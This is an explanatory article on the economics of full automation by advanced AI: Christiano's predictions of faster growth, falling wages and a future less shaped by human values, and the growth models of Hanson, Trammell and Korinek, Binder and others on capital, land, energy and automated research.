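# Economic consequences of advanced machine intelligence: faster growth, falling wages and futures not shaped by human values alone

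## What are the three claims, and what economics do they rest on?

Economists and computer scientists have asked for decades what would happen to an economy in which machines could do the work that people now do. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every task people do, at a cost below today's human wage for it. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, a short blog essay, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2014) named three consequences that he expected to matter far more than any others.

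First, Christiano expected the economy's growth rate to rise at least tenfold, and probably more, until resources became severely scarce. Four years might then bring more change than the last two hundred. Second, human wages would fall, "probably very far". Most people would not work, and those who did would mostly provide services that others value because a human provides them. He hoped that people would still be fairly rich in absolute terms, mainly because they would own some of the machines. Third, human values alone would no longer shape the future, because machines would make many of the decisions and might pursue things that people find worthless.

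He thought the wage claim was the most robust of the three, and knew of few serious objections to it. Once machines can do everything people can do equally well, employers will switch to them unless an unusual feat of coordination prevents it. He also thought faster growth was likely. He doubted that governments would regulate hard enough to stop either change, and he expected both to benefit people on balance. He described the claim about values as speculative, but thought it was the most important in the long run. The outcome it predicts would, in his view, probably be bad, and would be the easiest of the three to prevent through coordination.

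All of this is conditional on the machines arriving. Christiano gave human-level AI more than one chance in five of appearing in his lifetime; in the copy on Medium, Christiano made it more than one in four. He said explicitly that the wage claim describes the world once machines can do everything, and is no forecast for the next few years. Nor did he expect sudden jumps. Growth has been speeding up for most of history, and pay would start to fall, unequally, long before everyone became unemployable. Somebody who cites this year's employment figures against him is therefore mostly arguing with a different claim. (One later copy of the essay carries the date August 2013. That must be a slip, because Christiano mentions the video "Humans Need Not Apply", which came out in August 2014.)

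Growth economists have since put the first two claims into formal models. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek find it a robust result that automating production would speed up growth and shrink the share of income that goes to workers, but they call the effect on wages deeply uncertain. So falling wages, the claim Christiano thought safest, is the least settled in the models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists some models in which wages rise and others in which they collapse on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people). Growth in these models ranges from explosive to limited by bottlenecks.

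### Where the ideas came from

Christiano himself said that little of this was new. A modern version appears in Simon (1960), *The New Science of Management Decision*. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also worked on economics and management, predicted there that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The forecast failed, and people have quoted it ever since as an example of hype. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that Simon had paired this technological forecast with a much milder economic one. Simon expected people to go on working wherever they kept the greatest comparative advantage, such as in operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground or serving customers face to face.

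Comparative advantage is a rule for dividing up work. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, illustrates it with a person who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work. Giving the colleague all the secretarial work can still be more productive, provided the first person's lead is larger in management. Langlois thought that Simon's economic predictions of 1960 had held up remarkably well. But the rule only determines who does which job, not how much the job pays. Simon could therefore be right that people will always have something useful to do, and Christiano could also be right that they will earn very little for it.

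The economist Robin Hanson supplied the first formal model that closely matches Christiano's first two claims. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), a note he sent to an internet mailing list on 30 September 1998, reported that growth could easily rise tenfold or more and that wages could fall as fast as computer prices do. In his later paper, *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson 2001), wages rise with computer power at first and fall only once machines do most jobs. Hanson traced the underlying worry back to David Ricardo in 1821. Christiano pointed to Hanson's work on an economy of emulations (computer simulations of particular human brains) for the first two claims, and credited many of his own supporting arguments to the researcher Carl Shulman.

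### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, so a small difference in the yearly rate becomes a very large difference in the economy's size over time. The doubling time is the number of years an economy takes to double in size.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |

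Explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than today's, roughly 20–30% a year or more. Output grows about fifty-fold in fifteen years at 30%, or in two centuries at 2%. Christiano's picture of four years that outdo the last two hundred is more extreme than his factor of ten. An economy would have to grow by about 170% a year to expand fifty-fold in four years. He may have meant change in some looser sense than output.

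### How output turns into wages

Economists use a production function, a formula that gives an economy's total output from the amounts of its inputs. In the simplest version, Y = F(K, L), output Y depends on capital K and labour L. Capital here means produced equipment, including computers and robots, not money. If output grows by more than the extra capital and labour can account for, economists call the remainder growth in total factor productivity and usually attribute it to better technology.

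This formula determines the wage through the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. Suppose ten bakers bake 1,000 loaves a day and an eleventh would add 60. If bakers earn the equivalent of 40 loaves, a rival bakery gains by offering 50, and bidding continues until the wage reaches 60. A bakery that pays 70 loses ten loaves a day on its last baker, so it employs fewer. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in the first version of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, rely on the same reasoning, that in a competitive market a worker who earns less than the marginal product will get a better offer elsewhere.

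The average output of 100 loaves per baker doesn't affect that bidding. An economy can therefore become far more productive without paying its workers more, if an extra worker adds no more than before. The wage claim rests on the same reasoning. If a machine that costs 20 loaves a day can do everything the eleventh baker does, no owner has a reason to pay a baker more than 20.

The labour share is the fraction of total income paid as wages. Average pay equals the labour share times output per worker, and the two can move in opposite directions. With a share of 60% and output of $100,000 per worker, average pay is $60,000. If the share falls to 40% while output per worker doubles:

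0.40 × $200,000 = $80,000

Workers then receive a smaller slice and earn a third more.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the counted inputs double. If output doubles too, returns are constant. Trammell and Korinek defend the assumption of constant returns with a thought experiment: a second earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably produce as much as the first. Under constant returns and competition, wages and payments to capital add up to total output. Whether returns are constant depends on which inputs are counted. If people and machines double but land does not, output may less than double, which gives decreasing returns. If technology is counted as an input, returns can be increasing, because everyone can use the same invention at once.

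The last tool is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another while output is held constant. Most of the argument about automation depends on it. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero because each frame needs two wheels, so spare wheels add no bicycles. Perfect substitutes are at the other extreme and replace each other at a fixed rate, however much of each there is. When the elasticity is below one, economists call the inputs gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When it is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and output can keep growing even if only one of them increases.

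A standard formula with a constant elasticity illustrates the difference. The economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, which gives workers half of all income. Capital then grows to 100 units while labour and technology stay the same.

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | × 2 | 50% → 99% | × 3.9 |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | × 30 | 50% → 9% | × 5.5 |
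| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | × 50 | 50% → 1% | unchanged |

When machinery and workers are complements, a hundred times the machinery barely doubles output, and nearly all of the income goes to the scarce workers. When they are substitutes, output rises enormously and the labour share collapses. Yet the wage doesn't fall in any row, and other numbers would not change that. Trammell and Korinek show that with two inputs, constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to capital, more capital never lowers what an extra worker adds to output.

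Simon reached a related conclusion in a book of 1965, and Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out the reasoning. Take a good with a price of 1. Under competition the price equals the cost of making it:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Here w is the wage, r the interest rate, and a and b the labour and capital that one unit of the good requires. An invention reduces a or b. If r doesn't change, w must rise to bring the left side back to 1. The one way Simon saw for technology to lower wages was by requiring so much additional capital that interest rates rose sharply. Full automation could well be such a case, because owners could use capital profitably without workers, and might divert equipment that used to make workers productive. The wage claim needs a mechanism of this kind, or a limit such as scarce land, because plentiful machines alone are not enough to lower wages.

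### The two regularities that would break

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that in industrial economies output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and that labour receives a roughly constant share of output. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts. The growth rate in the leading economies has been about 2% a year, and the labour share about two thirds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) ask whether AI is compatible with both having stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, and whether we should expect them to remain so.

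To explain why the two facts have held together, Trammell and Korinek start with the elasticity, which today seems to be no higher than one. Adding capital alone therefore soon does little to raise output, much as in the first row of the table. Capital grows along with output, because people invest part of what they produce, but the number of workers does not. Labour therefore limits growth, and the most profitable inventions are those that let each worker do more. If such inventions raise the effective amount of labour by 2% a year and saving makes capital grow at the same rate, constant returns imply that output also grows by 2%. The proportions between the inputs do not change, so neither does the division of income.

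Both facts depend on machines needing workers. If capital became a good enough substitute for labour, the supply of workers would no longer limit the production of new machines, and growth could continue on capital alone. Output would grow faster and faster as the labour share fell towards zero.

The second fact already seems to hold less well in the United States. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report official figures that put the labour share at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019. A 16% rise in output per worker was enough to keep average pay from falling as a result, and at 2% a year that takes between seven and eight years. Autor and Kausik also estimate that the falling share itself accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output by more than enough to offset workers' smaller share.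 The estimate assumes that markets are competitive and that technology caused the decline. If growing market power caused it instead, they would expect the falling share to have lowered wages directly. In the eleven other rich countries they studied, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021.

Under full automation the same multiplication involves much larger numbers, and average pay can rise or fall. If the labour share drops from 60% to 1%, average pay falls by a sixth when output per worker rises fifty-fold, but rises by two thirds when output per worker rises a hundred-fold.

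## Would growth speed up if machines replaced workers but technology stood still?

Labour limits growth today because people can build more machines but not more workers. Suppose an economy saves 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and pays a third of its income to the owners of capital. Doubling the machinery without adding workers or improving technology doubles the wear but raises output by only about a quarter. Once the capital stock is worth four years of output, all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines (5% × 4 = 20%) and growth stops. Only more workers or better technology can restart it. This example assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour. With a lower elasticity, growth would stop sooner.

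### Machines that make machines

Full automation removes this limit, most simply when machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Each of the L workers produces B, and each unit of capital produces A. Machines are themselves part of output, so Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out, capital changes each year by

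s(AK + BL) − dK

As machines multiply, the human contribution BL becomes negligible, and capital and output both grow at the rate

g = sA − d

Nothing in this formula refers to better technology. Growth continues because the machines that do the work also build more machines.

If a machine produces output worth its own cost in a year (A = 1), the saving rate is 30% and machines wear out at 10% a year, long-run growth is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1, or 20% a year. If people produce 60 units at the start and machines produce 40, the economy develops as follows.

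| Year | Output from people | Output from machines | Total | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| 5 | 60 | 233 | 293 | 20% |
| 10 | 60 | 715 | 775 | 8% |
| 20 | 60 | 4,894 | 4,954 | 1% |

Workers produce and earn the same in year 20 as in year 0. Their share collapses only because everything else has grown.

The result depends heavily on A. With the same saving and wear, growth is 2% at A = 0.4 and zero at A = 1/3, where machines wear out as fast as they copy themselves. Full automation therefore makes growth depend on how quickly machines can reproduce, which people can try to measure, but it does not guarantee explosive growth. If machines also kept getting better at building machines, as automated research might allow, the growth rate itself would keep rising.

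### Hanson's model of 2001

Hanson asked a slightly different question. Technology in his model keeps improving, but no faster than before the machines arrive. With his "conservative" numbers, output is

Y = T × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

T is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. L is the number of workers, human or machine. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to rule out growth that accelerates without limit. He also assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year, that computer prices halve every two years, and that the interest rate is constant under steady growth. Less cautiously, he assumed that capital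 lasts forever and becomes productive as soon as someone pays for it.

At first a machine that could replace a worker costs too much, so nobody builds one. Computers help people do their jobs, and wages rise in step with output per person. As prices fall, a machine worker eventually earns its owner as much as an ordinary computer that costs the same. Investors then build as many as they can profitably use, and the wage for any worker drops to what a machine can earn.

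Hanson's growth formula adds up the sources of growth, each weighted by its exponent, and divides by one minus the exponents of the inputs that people can accumulate. Halving every two years is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Before and after the change, the formula gives:

Before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 4.3%

After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.77) = 45%

Both results match the paper. The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. (The 45% is a continuous rate, and an economy growing at that rate is 57% larger after a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, quote Hanson's figure as 40%, which is a little low.)

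Falling computer prices account for nine tenths of the numerator in the second calculation. If those prices stopped falling once machines took over, growth would be 1% ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before. If general technology also stopped improving, growth would eventually stop. Hanson's tenfold acceleration therefore requires computers to keep getting cheaper, because it comes from switching a quarter of the economy's inputs, by weight, from people, who multiply slowly, to a product whose price falls very fast. Growth in Y = AK + BL needs no such progress because the model has constant returns, and that assumption explains much of the disagreement about what happens when technology stands still.

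Wages in the model fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. Hanson noted that they could end up below what a human needs to survive. The machine workforce doubles about every ten months. People could still grow richer if they kept a constant fraction of the capital. Wages could keep rising if customers insisted on being served by humans. When such services have a weight of 0.05 in production, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with total output.

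Hanson then replaced the sudden switch with a range of jobs that computers take over gradually, starting where the human advantage is smallest. The change is still quick. In one example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large three quarters of the way up the range as it is one quarter of the way up. Machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, while output per person grows by 22% a year. In another variation, technology improves with production experience. Moving a weight of just 0.009 from people to machines then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to little more than one. Because such a small change has so large an effect, the model is a poor guide to exact growth rates, and Hanson based his main results on the version with steady progress.

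### When a costly robot becomes worth building

Machines replace workers in Hanson's model because computers get cheaper. But rising wages would have the same effect even if robots never improved. The idea that high wages encourage automation goes back at least to Habakkuk in 1962, and Trammell and Korinek apply it to machines that can do every task.

Suppose a robot that does one worker's job always costs the same amount of output. General technology keeps improving, so wages rise, but the return on ordinary equipment stays constant because capital grows along with output. Saving a worker's wage therefore becomes more and more valuable compared with the alternative use of the money. If capital earns a third of income, robots become the better investment once

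capital per worker > ½ × price of the robot

Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, which is about $424,000 of capital per worker. By this rule, a robot that could fully replace an average worker, and lasted as long as other equipment, would already be worth buying at any price below about $850,000. If it cost $10 million, it would not be worth buying until capital per worker reached $5 million, which would take about 125 years at 2% growth.

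Trammell and Korinek conclude that an economy with fast growth and a collapsing labour share will probably arrive at some point, whether or not current data suggest that it is close. Their conclusion requires only that someone can build machines that can replace workers, at some constant price, and that wages keep rising. The constant price is the weak assumption. If people had to do much of the work of building robots, the price would rise with wages and the change would come later.

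### Land and natural resources

Robots also need space, metals and energy, and limits on these are the main physical reason to doubt explosive growth. Some models leave these limits out. In *Hardware and Software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) expect growth to become about ten times faster once software can replace human thinking and output depends on compute alone, but they treat raw materials and energy as free and unlimited.

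How much a fixed resource slows growth depends on how easily other things can replace it. If land and everything else are gross complements, land eventually caps output and its owners collect nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. They instead assume an elasticity of substitution of one, at which land keeps a constant share of income and slows growth without capping output.

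Let c be the share of income that goes to capital once machines have replaced labour. Output then grows at the rate of technology growth plus c times the growth of capital. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, because people build it out of output:

g = technology growth + c × g

g = technology growth ÷ (1 − c)

A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. The extra output pays for 1% more capital, which raises output by a further c%, where c is capital's share, and so on. The larger c is, the more slowly these gains shrink.

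| Capital share | Growth with 1% technology growth |
|---|---|
| 33% (today) | 1.5% |
| 77% (Hanson's exponents) | 4.3% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |

Automation alone can raise growth from 1.5% to 20% if only 5% of income goes to land and resources. If 10% does, growth is half as fast.

Without technology growth, the formula gives zero growth, so land eventually stops a robot economy from growing. That may take a very long time. If land with a 5% share is added to the earlier example (A = 1, 30% saving, 10% wear), machine output grows by 19% a year at first, and still by 13% after the number of machines has risen a hundredfold. Wages are more vulnerable to scarce land than growth is.

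The 5% is an upper estimate for today. Eden and Kuruc (2024) calculated in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* that less than 5% of world income goes to the owners of natural resources (energy, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture). The share has shown no trend for half a century, even though the world's population doubled. If resources had been strong complements, and technology had done nothing to save on them, their share should have risen. But the estimate excludes urban land. Eden and Kuruc also assume that future populations will stay close to past experience, and a robot economy a hundred times the size of today's would be far outside it.

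The physical room for expansion is large but finite. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If resource use had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching these limits, which would take 25 years at 20% a year. They think such limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, although it might not last long.

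### How fast could a robot economy copy itself?

Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate that, with fixed technology and constant returns to scale, digital workers would push growth above 30% a year if the AI that replaces one worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is again the saving rate. They put the cost of enough computing power to match a human brain at about $15,000. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough. If the brain's work takes ten times as much computing, even saving all output would barely be enough. Their estimate leaves out robot bodies and ignores wear. With wear of 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%.

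*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, started from physical production instead. It used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), combines these tables with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. With this information, one can calculate the fastest rate at which all industries could grow together if they reinvested everything.

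Suppose the economy had a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 70 cents' worth of equipment, a tenth of which (7 cents) wears out each year. That leaves 43 cents for new equipment, so the industry can grow by 0.43 ÷ 0.70, or 61% a year. Binder's actual calculation covers 398 industries and finds the best mix of them. With free machine labour and current operating hours, the result is also 61%. He then added complications one at a time.

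| Added to the calculation | Doubling time, current hours | Doubling time, round-the-clock staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Free machine labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much capital for mining, oil and gas | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

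Only the slowest of these cases, at about 26% a year, falls short of Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% threshold for explosive growth. The robots add little because they are cheap compared with the work they do. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. In the series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time at current hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years, so Binder's article goes too far when it claims that such an increase would not slow growth significantly.

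Energy is a bigger problem than the table suggests. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. When Binder modelled a fully electric economy separately, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, not counting construction delays. The table's third row gives only 1.0 years. In the discussion below the first part, Binder also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough. Metals are a smaller problem, and copper is the hardest case. A tenfold expansion would bring copper mines close to the ore quality at which extraction suddenly takes at least a hundred times more energy, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

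These rates describe an economy with the ideal mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today and would make up 17% in that mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a small self-copying sector starts with investment from the existing economy and eventually outgrows it. If investors put 5% of today's output into such a sector each year, its capital is worth two years of its output, and it grows at 50% a year, the sector would take about six years to match the rest of the economy, despite doubling every 17 months. Binder likewise expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. The third part estimates that doubling times could fall to four to eight months if producers adapted their methods to cheap machine labour, using only techniques that American industry has used at some time since 1947.

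No country has come close to such rates. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. China's record is the nearest evidence of how fast a real country can build, though a robot economy might grow faster because China was still short of skilled workers and equipment. Readers of Binder's series doubted that the most advanced chip factories, which take years to build, could double every year. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the total capital, but admitted that he had not studied this bottleneck in detail. All of his rates also assume that machines can do every task the growing industries need, so even one task they can't do could slow growth.

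Binder measured physical output and did not try to convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. A robot economy could therefore double its output of machines and factories every year while official GDP grew much more slowly.

One reader asked who would buy all these goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary consumption could absorb the first three doublings of output. Growth after that would depend on owners who reinvest for other reasons, such as commercial or military rivalry. If two equal countries could both grow by 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other consumed half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

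## Would growth speed up if machines took over research?

With fixed technology, a robot economy grows no faster than its machines can copy themselves. If machines also did the research, they could design better machines, which could then do more research. Christiano gave the simplest version of this argument. Suppose a year of human effort halves the cost of the hardware and software for some task. Once such hardware and software can do research, the same budget pays for twice the effort, so the next halving takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The whole infinite series is over within two years:

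1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Christiano thought it very unlikely that reality would be so simple. Intellectual effort has diminishing returns, so each improvement may take more work than the last. Cheaper computing also may not mean faster thinking. If computing costs half as much, a laboratory can run two machine researchers instead of one, but that is not the same as running one that thinks twice as fast. He expected the process to go far beyond human-level ability before these problems stopped it, but left the argument for that to another essay.

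### A model of research

Economists usually represent both problems with a formula that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort, technology grows at a rate proportional to

A^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. At β = 0, it gets no harder. At β = 1, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once technology has doubled. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. At λ = ½, doubling the effort makes progress only 41% faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

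Today R grows only as fast as societies can train and pay more researchers. If machines do the research, R can grow with A. Better technology raises output, and part of that output pays for more machine researchers. The link is more direct with software, because if a program needs half as much computing, the same computers can run twice as many copies.

If research effort is proportional to A, and λ = 1, technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(1−β). Each doubling of technology then takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

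| β | First four doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 2.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |

The first row is Christiano's story. At β = 0.5, progress gets harder, but each doubling still takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate rises with the size of the thing growing and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Technology can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before then. Growth is steady at β = 1, and at β = 2 it keeps slowing, even though machines do all the research and their number keeps rising.

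For other values of λ, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type II explosion, in which output would reach infinity in finite time. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Machines that do all production work and improve at a steady pace produce a Type I explosion.

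### How much technology does research effort buy?

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, which is how many times technology doubles each time total research effort doubles. If it is above one, automated research accelerates without outside help. When growth is steady, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so economists can estimate the ratio by comparing the two growth rates. They can't tell from this comparison whether both exponents are large or both are small.

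Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates of this ratio. Bloom and colleagues (2020) put it at about 1/3 for the whole economy. Their estimate is low because the leading economies have multiplied their researchers for more than a century without technology growing any faster. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that effective research effort has grown less than the number of researchers, because average ability falls as a larger share of the population goes into research. Correcting for this raises the ratio to about 3/5. The corrected figure is the better guide to machine research, because a company can run many copies of its best model instead of adding less able researchers.

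The ratio is much higher in computing. Engineers doubled the efficiency of semiconductors about every 18 months while the research workforce grew a fifth as fast, which implies a ratio of about 5. That figure is too high if the industry also gained from advances made elsewhere. For AI software, Eth and Davidson (2025) found that the computing power needed for many capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than this efficiency, so the ratio is above one.

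The estimates therefore put the economy as a whole on one side of the threshold and computing on the other. AI could improve explosively while most other technology did not. At a ratio of 1/3, automated research could not sustain even steady exponential growth with a constant population. With a growing population, automating research changes the long-run growth rate of technology as follows:

Before: population growth × λ/β

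After: population growth × λ/(β − λ)

If the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% at a ratio of 1/3 and from 0.6% to 1.5% at a ratio of 3/5, which is far from explosive in both cases.

The shift to machine researchers could still bring a long burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and as efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years, and another five years at that pace would raise the number of virtual researchers to 640 million.

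Suppose research effort suddenly rises 64-fold and then stays constant, with λ = ½ and β = 1.5. Technology growth jumps from 1% a year to 8%. After 15 years, technology has doubled and growth has fallen to 2.8%. After 58 years, technology has quadrupled and growth is back at 1%. At a steady 1%, quadrupling would have taken 139 years. This example ignores any further increase in research effort. Trammell and Korinek also point out that the burst of growth might never end, because faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do all other work too.

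These estimates all describe research done by humans, and machines may have different exponents. Adding human effort means adding separate brains, which exchange ideas slowly. Extra machine effort could instead go into larger, well-connected systems, which might raise λ. Trammell and Korinek compare the human case to a population whose members must all live on separate farms and can never gather in laboratories or cities.

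β might fall as well. People have to spend years learning what others already know, and they can combine only a few ideas at a time. A machine could absorb far more. But β may also be high because researchers have already found the easiest ideas. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare this to fishing, where AI could replace the fishermen but would leave the pond as it was. Past data on human research can't settle how much of β comes from the fishermen and how much from the pond.

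### When machines do the production work too

The feedback becomes much stronger if machines also produce the goods. Let α (alpha) be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and let ξ (xi) be the percentage by which technology growth speeds up when capital rises by 1%. As in the earlier formula for growth with fixed land, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1/(1−α) percent. This speeds up research by ξ/(1−α) percent, while the harder problems that remain slow it down by β percent. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if

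ξ/(1 − α) > β

When machines do all research, ξ equals λ, and the condition simplifies to α > 1 − λ/β. If they do half the research, ξ equals λ/2.

| Returns to research (λ/β) | α needed if machines do all research | α needed if machines do half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | above 0.67 | above 0.83 |
| 3/5 | above 0.40 | above 0.70 |
| 1 | above 0 | above 0.50 |

Today α is about one third. With the correction for researchers' ability, which economists have only recently begun to make, an economy where machines did all the research would need only slightly more automation in production than we have now. With the lower estimate, machines would have to take on half of labour's present weight in production.

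Aghion, Jones and Jones pointed out that growth can explode without full automation. If machines do half the work in both production and research, with λ = 1, then ξ/(1−α) is 1 and growth explodes whenever β is below 1. (Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct proof, and Jones's annotated copy of the chapter links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.) The result requires an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With a lower elasticity, any task that only people can do eventually holds back all the others, so growth could explode only if machines took over every task.

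If machines do all production work and resources are no constraint, α is 1 and growth is hyperbolic for any positive ξ, however large β is. If land and other resources receive 5% of income, α falls to 0.95 and growth is hyperbolic when 20ξ > β, which holds even for β = 3 if ξ is above 0.15. Resources might limit growth more as they become scarcer, and growth would then eventually slow if λ is below β. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration before that happens. At λ/β = 1/3, growth would start to slow only once resource owners received about a third of all income.

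### Limits on automated research

The formula's explanation for why more researchers have not produced faster growth is that ideas get harder to find. Some economists prefer another explanation, that research may consist of steps that have to follow one another, so that beyond some point extra researchers add nothing. Progress would then have a maximum speed, and automated research could bring the economy closer to that maximum but not beyond it. Christiano's distinction between cheap and fast matters more here, because a billion cheap researchers can't shorten an experiment that takes a year. Trammell and Korinek reply that better technology may raise the maximum, for instance if faster hardware shortens each step. They think one can only speculate for now about how far it would rise.

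Research also needs equipment, which for AI means mainly compute, the stock of computing power available to run AI and its experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes AI researchers. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 13 times as fast. Adding labour always speeds up progress in this formula, but if compute and labour were gross complements, its speed would soon reach a ceiling.

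The estimate that returns to software research exceed one also depends on whether compute is counted as an input. In an invented example, software efficiency doubles every year, the number of researchers doubles every two years, and their compute doubles every eight months. Counting only researchers, the returns are 2, well above the threshold. But on Greenblatt's weights, the combined input doubles 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.95 times a year, so a doubling of both inputs produces about 1.05 doublings of software efficiency. If AI then multiplies only the labour, a doubling of labour produces 0.55 × 1.05, or about 0.58, doublings, and software progress would slow down unless someone kept adding chips. Researchers' compute has grown in reality too, and Trammell and Korinek warn that the software estimate leaves out other inputs. That estimate is the weakest of their four figures, and the case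 for an explosion in software alone depends on it.

A shortage of data could be another limit. People learn much of what they know by doing things, so a machine that has read everything may still need records of what happens in factories, hospitals and offices. Trammell and Korinek suggest that much recent AI progress came from finding ways to use the internet's huge stock of text and images, and that the next advances may require data that the economy has yet to generate. In that case, useful research would grow with economic output rather than computing power. An economy with automated production would generate such data quickly, but if software research advanced far faster than the rest of the economy, it would soon run short of data.

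Trammell and Korinek report that the data needed to train AI to a given capability has also roughly halved each year. They suggest that people may still learn about 10,000 times more efficiently than AI, a gap that would take 13 more halvings to close. At the recent pace, machines would learn as efficiently as people in the late 2030s, and automated research could make that happen sooner.

The last objection is that faster research could weaken the incentive to invest in it. Say an invention costs $1 million to develop and earns $500,000 a year until a better one replaces it, a process economists call creative destruction. The invention must stay ahead for two years to pay for itself. If investors expect rivals using AI to replace it after one year, they won't fund it. Aghion, Jones and Jones model an invention that requires a first step by machines and a second by people. As the machines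 get faster, each invention becomes obsolete sooner, the return on the human step falls towards zero, and growth tapers off. This would limit only research done for profit. Automation should also make inventions cheaper to develop, and governments could pay for research that companies no longer find worthwhile.

### Measurements from late 2026

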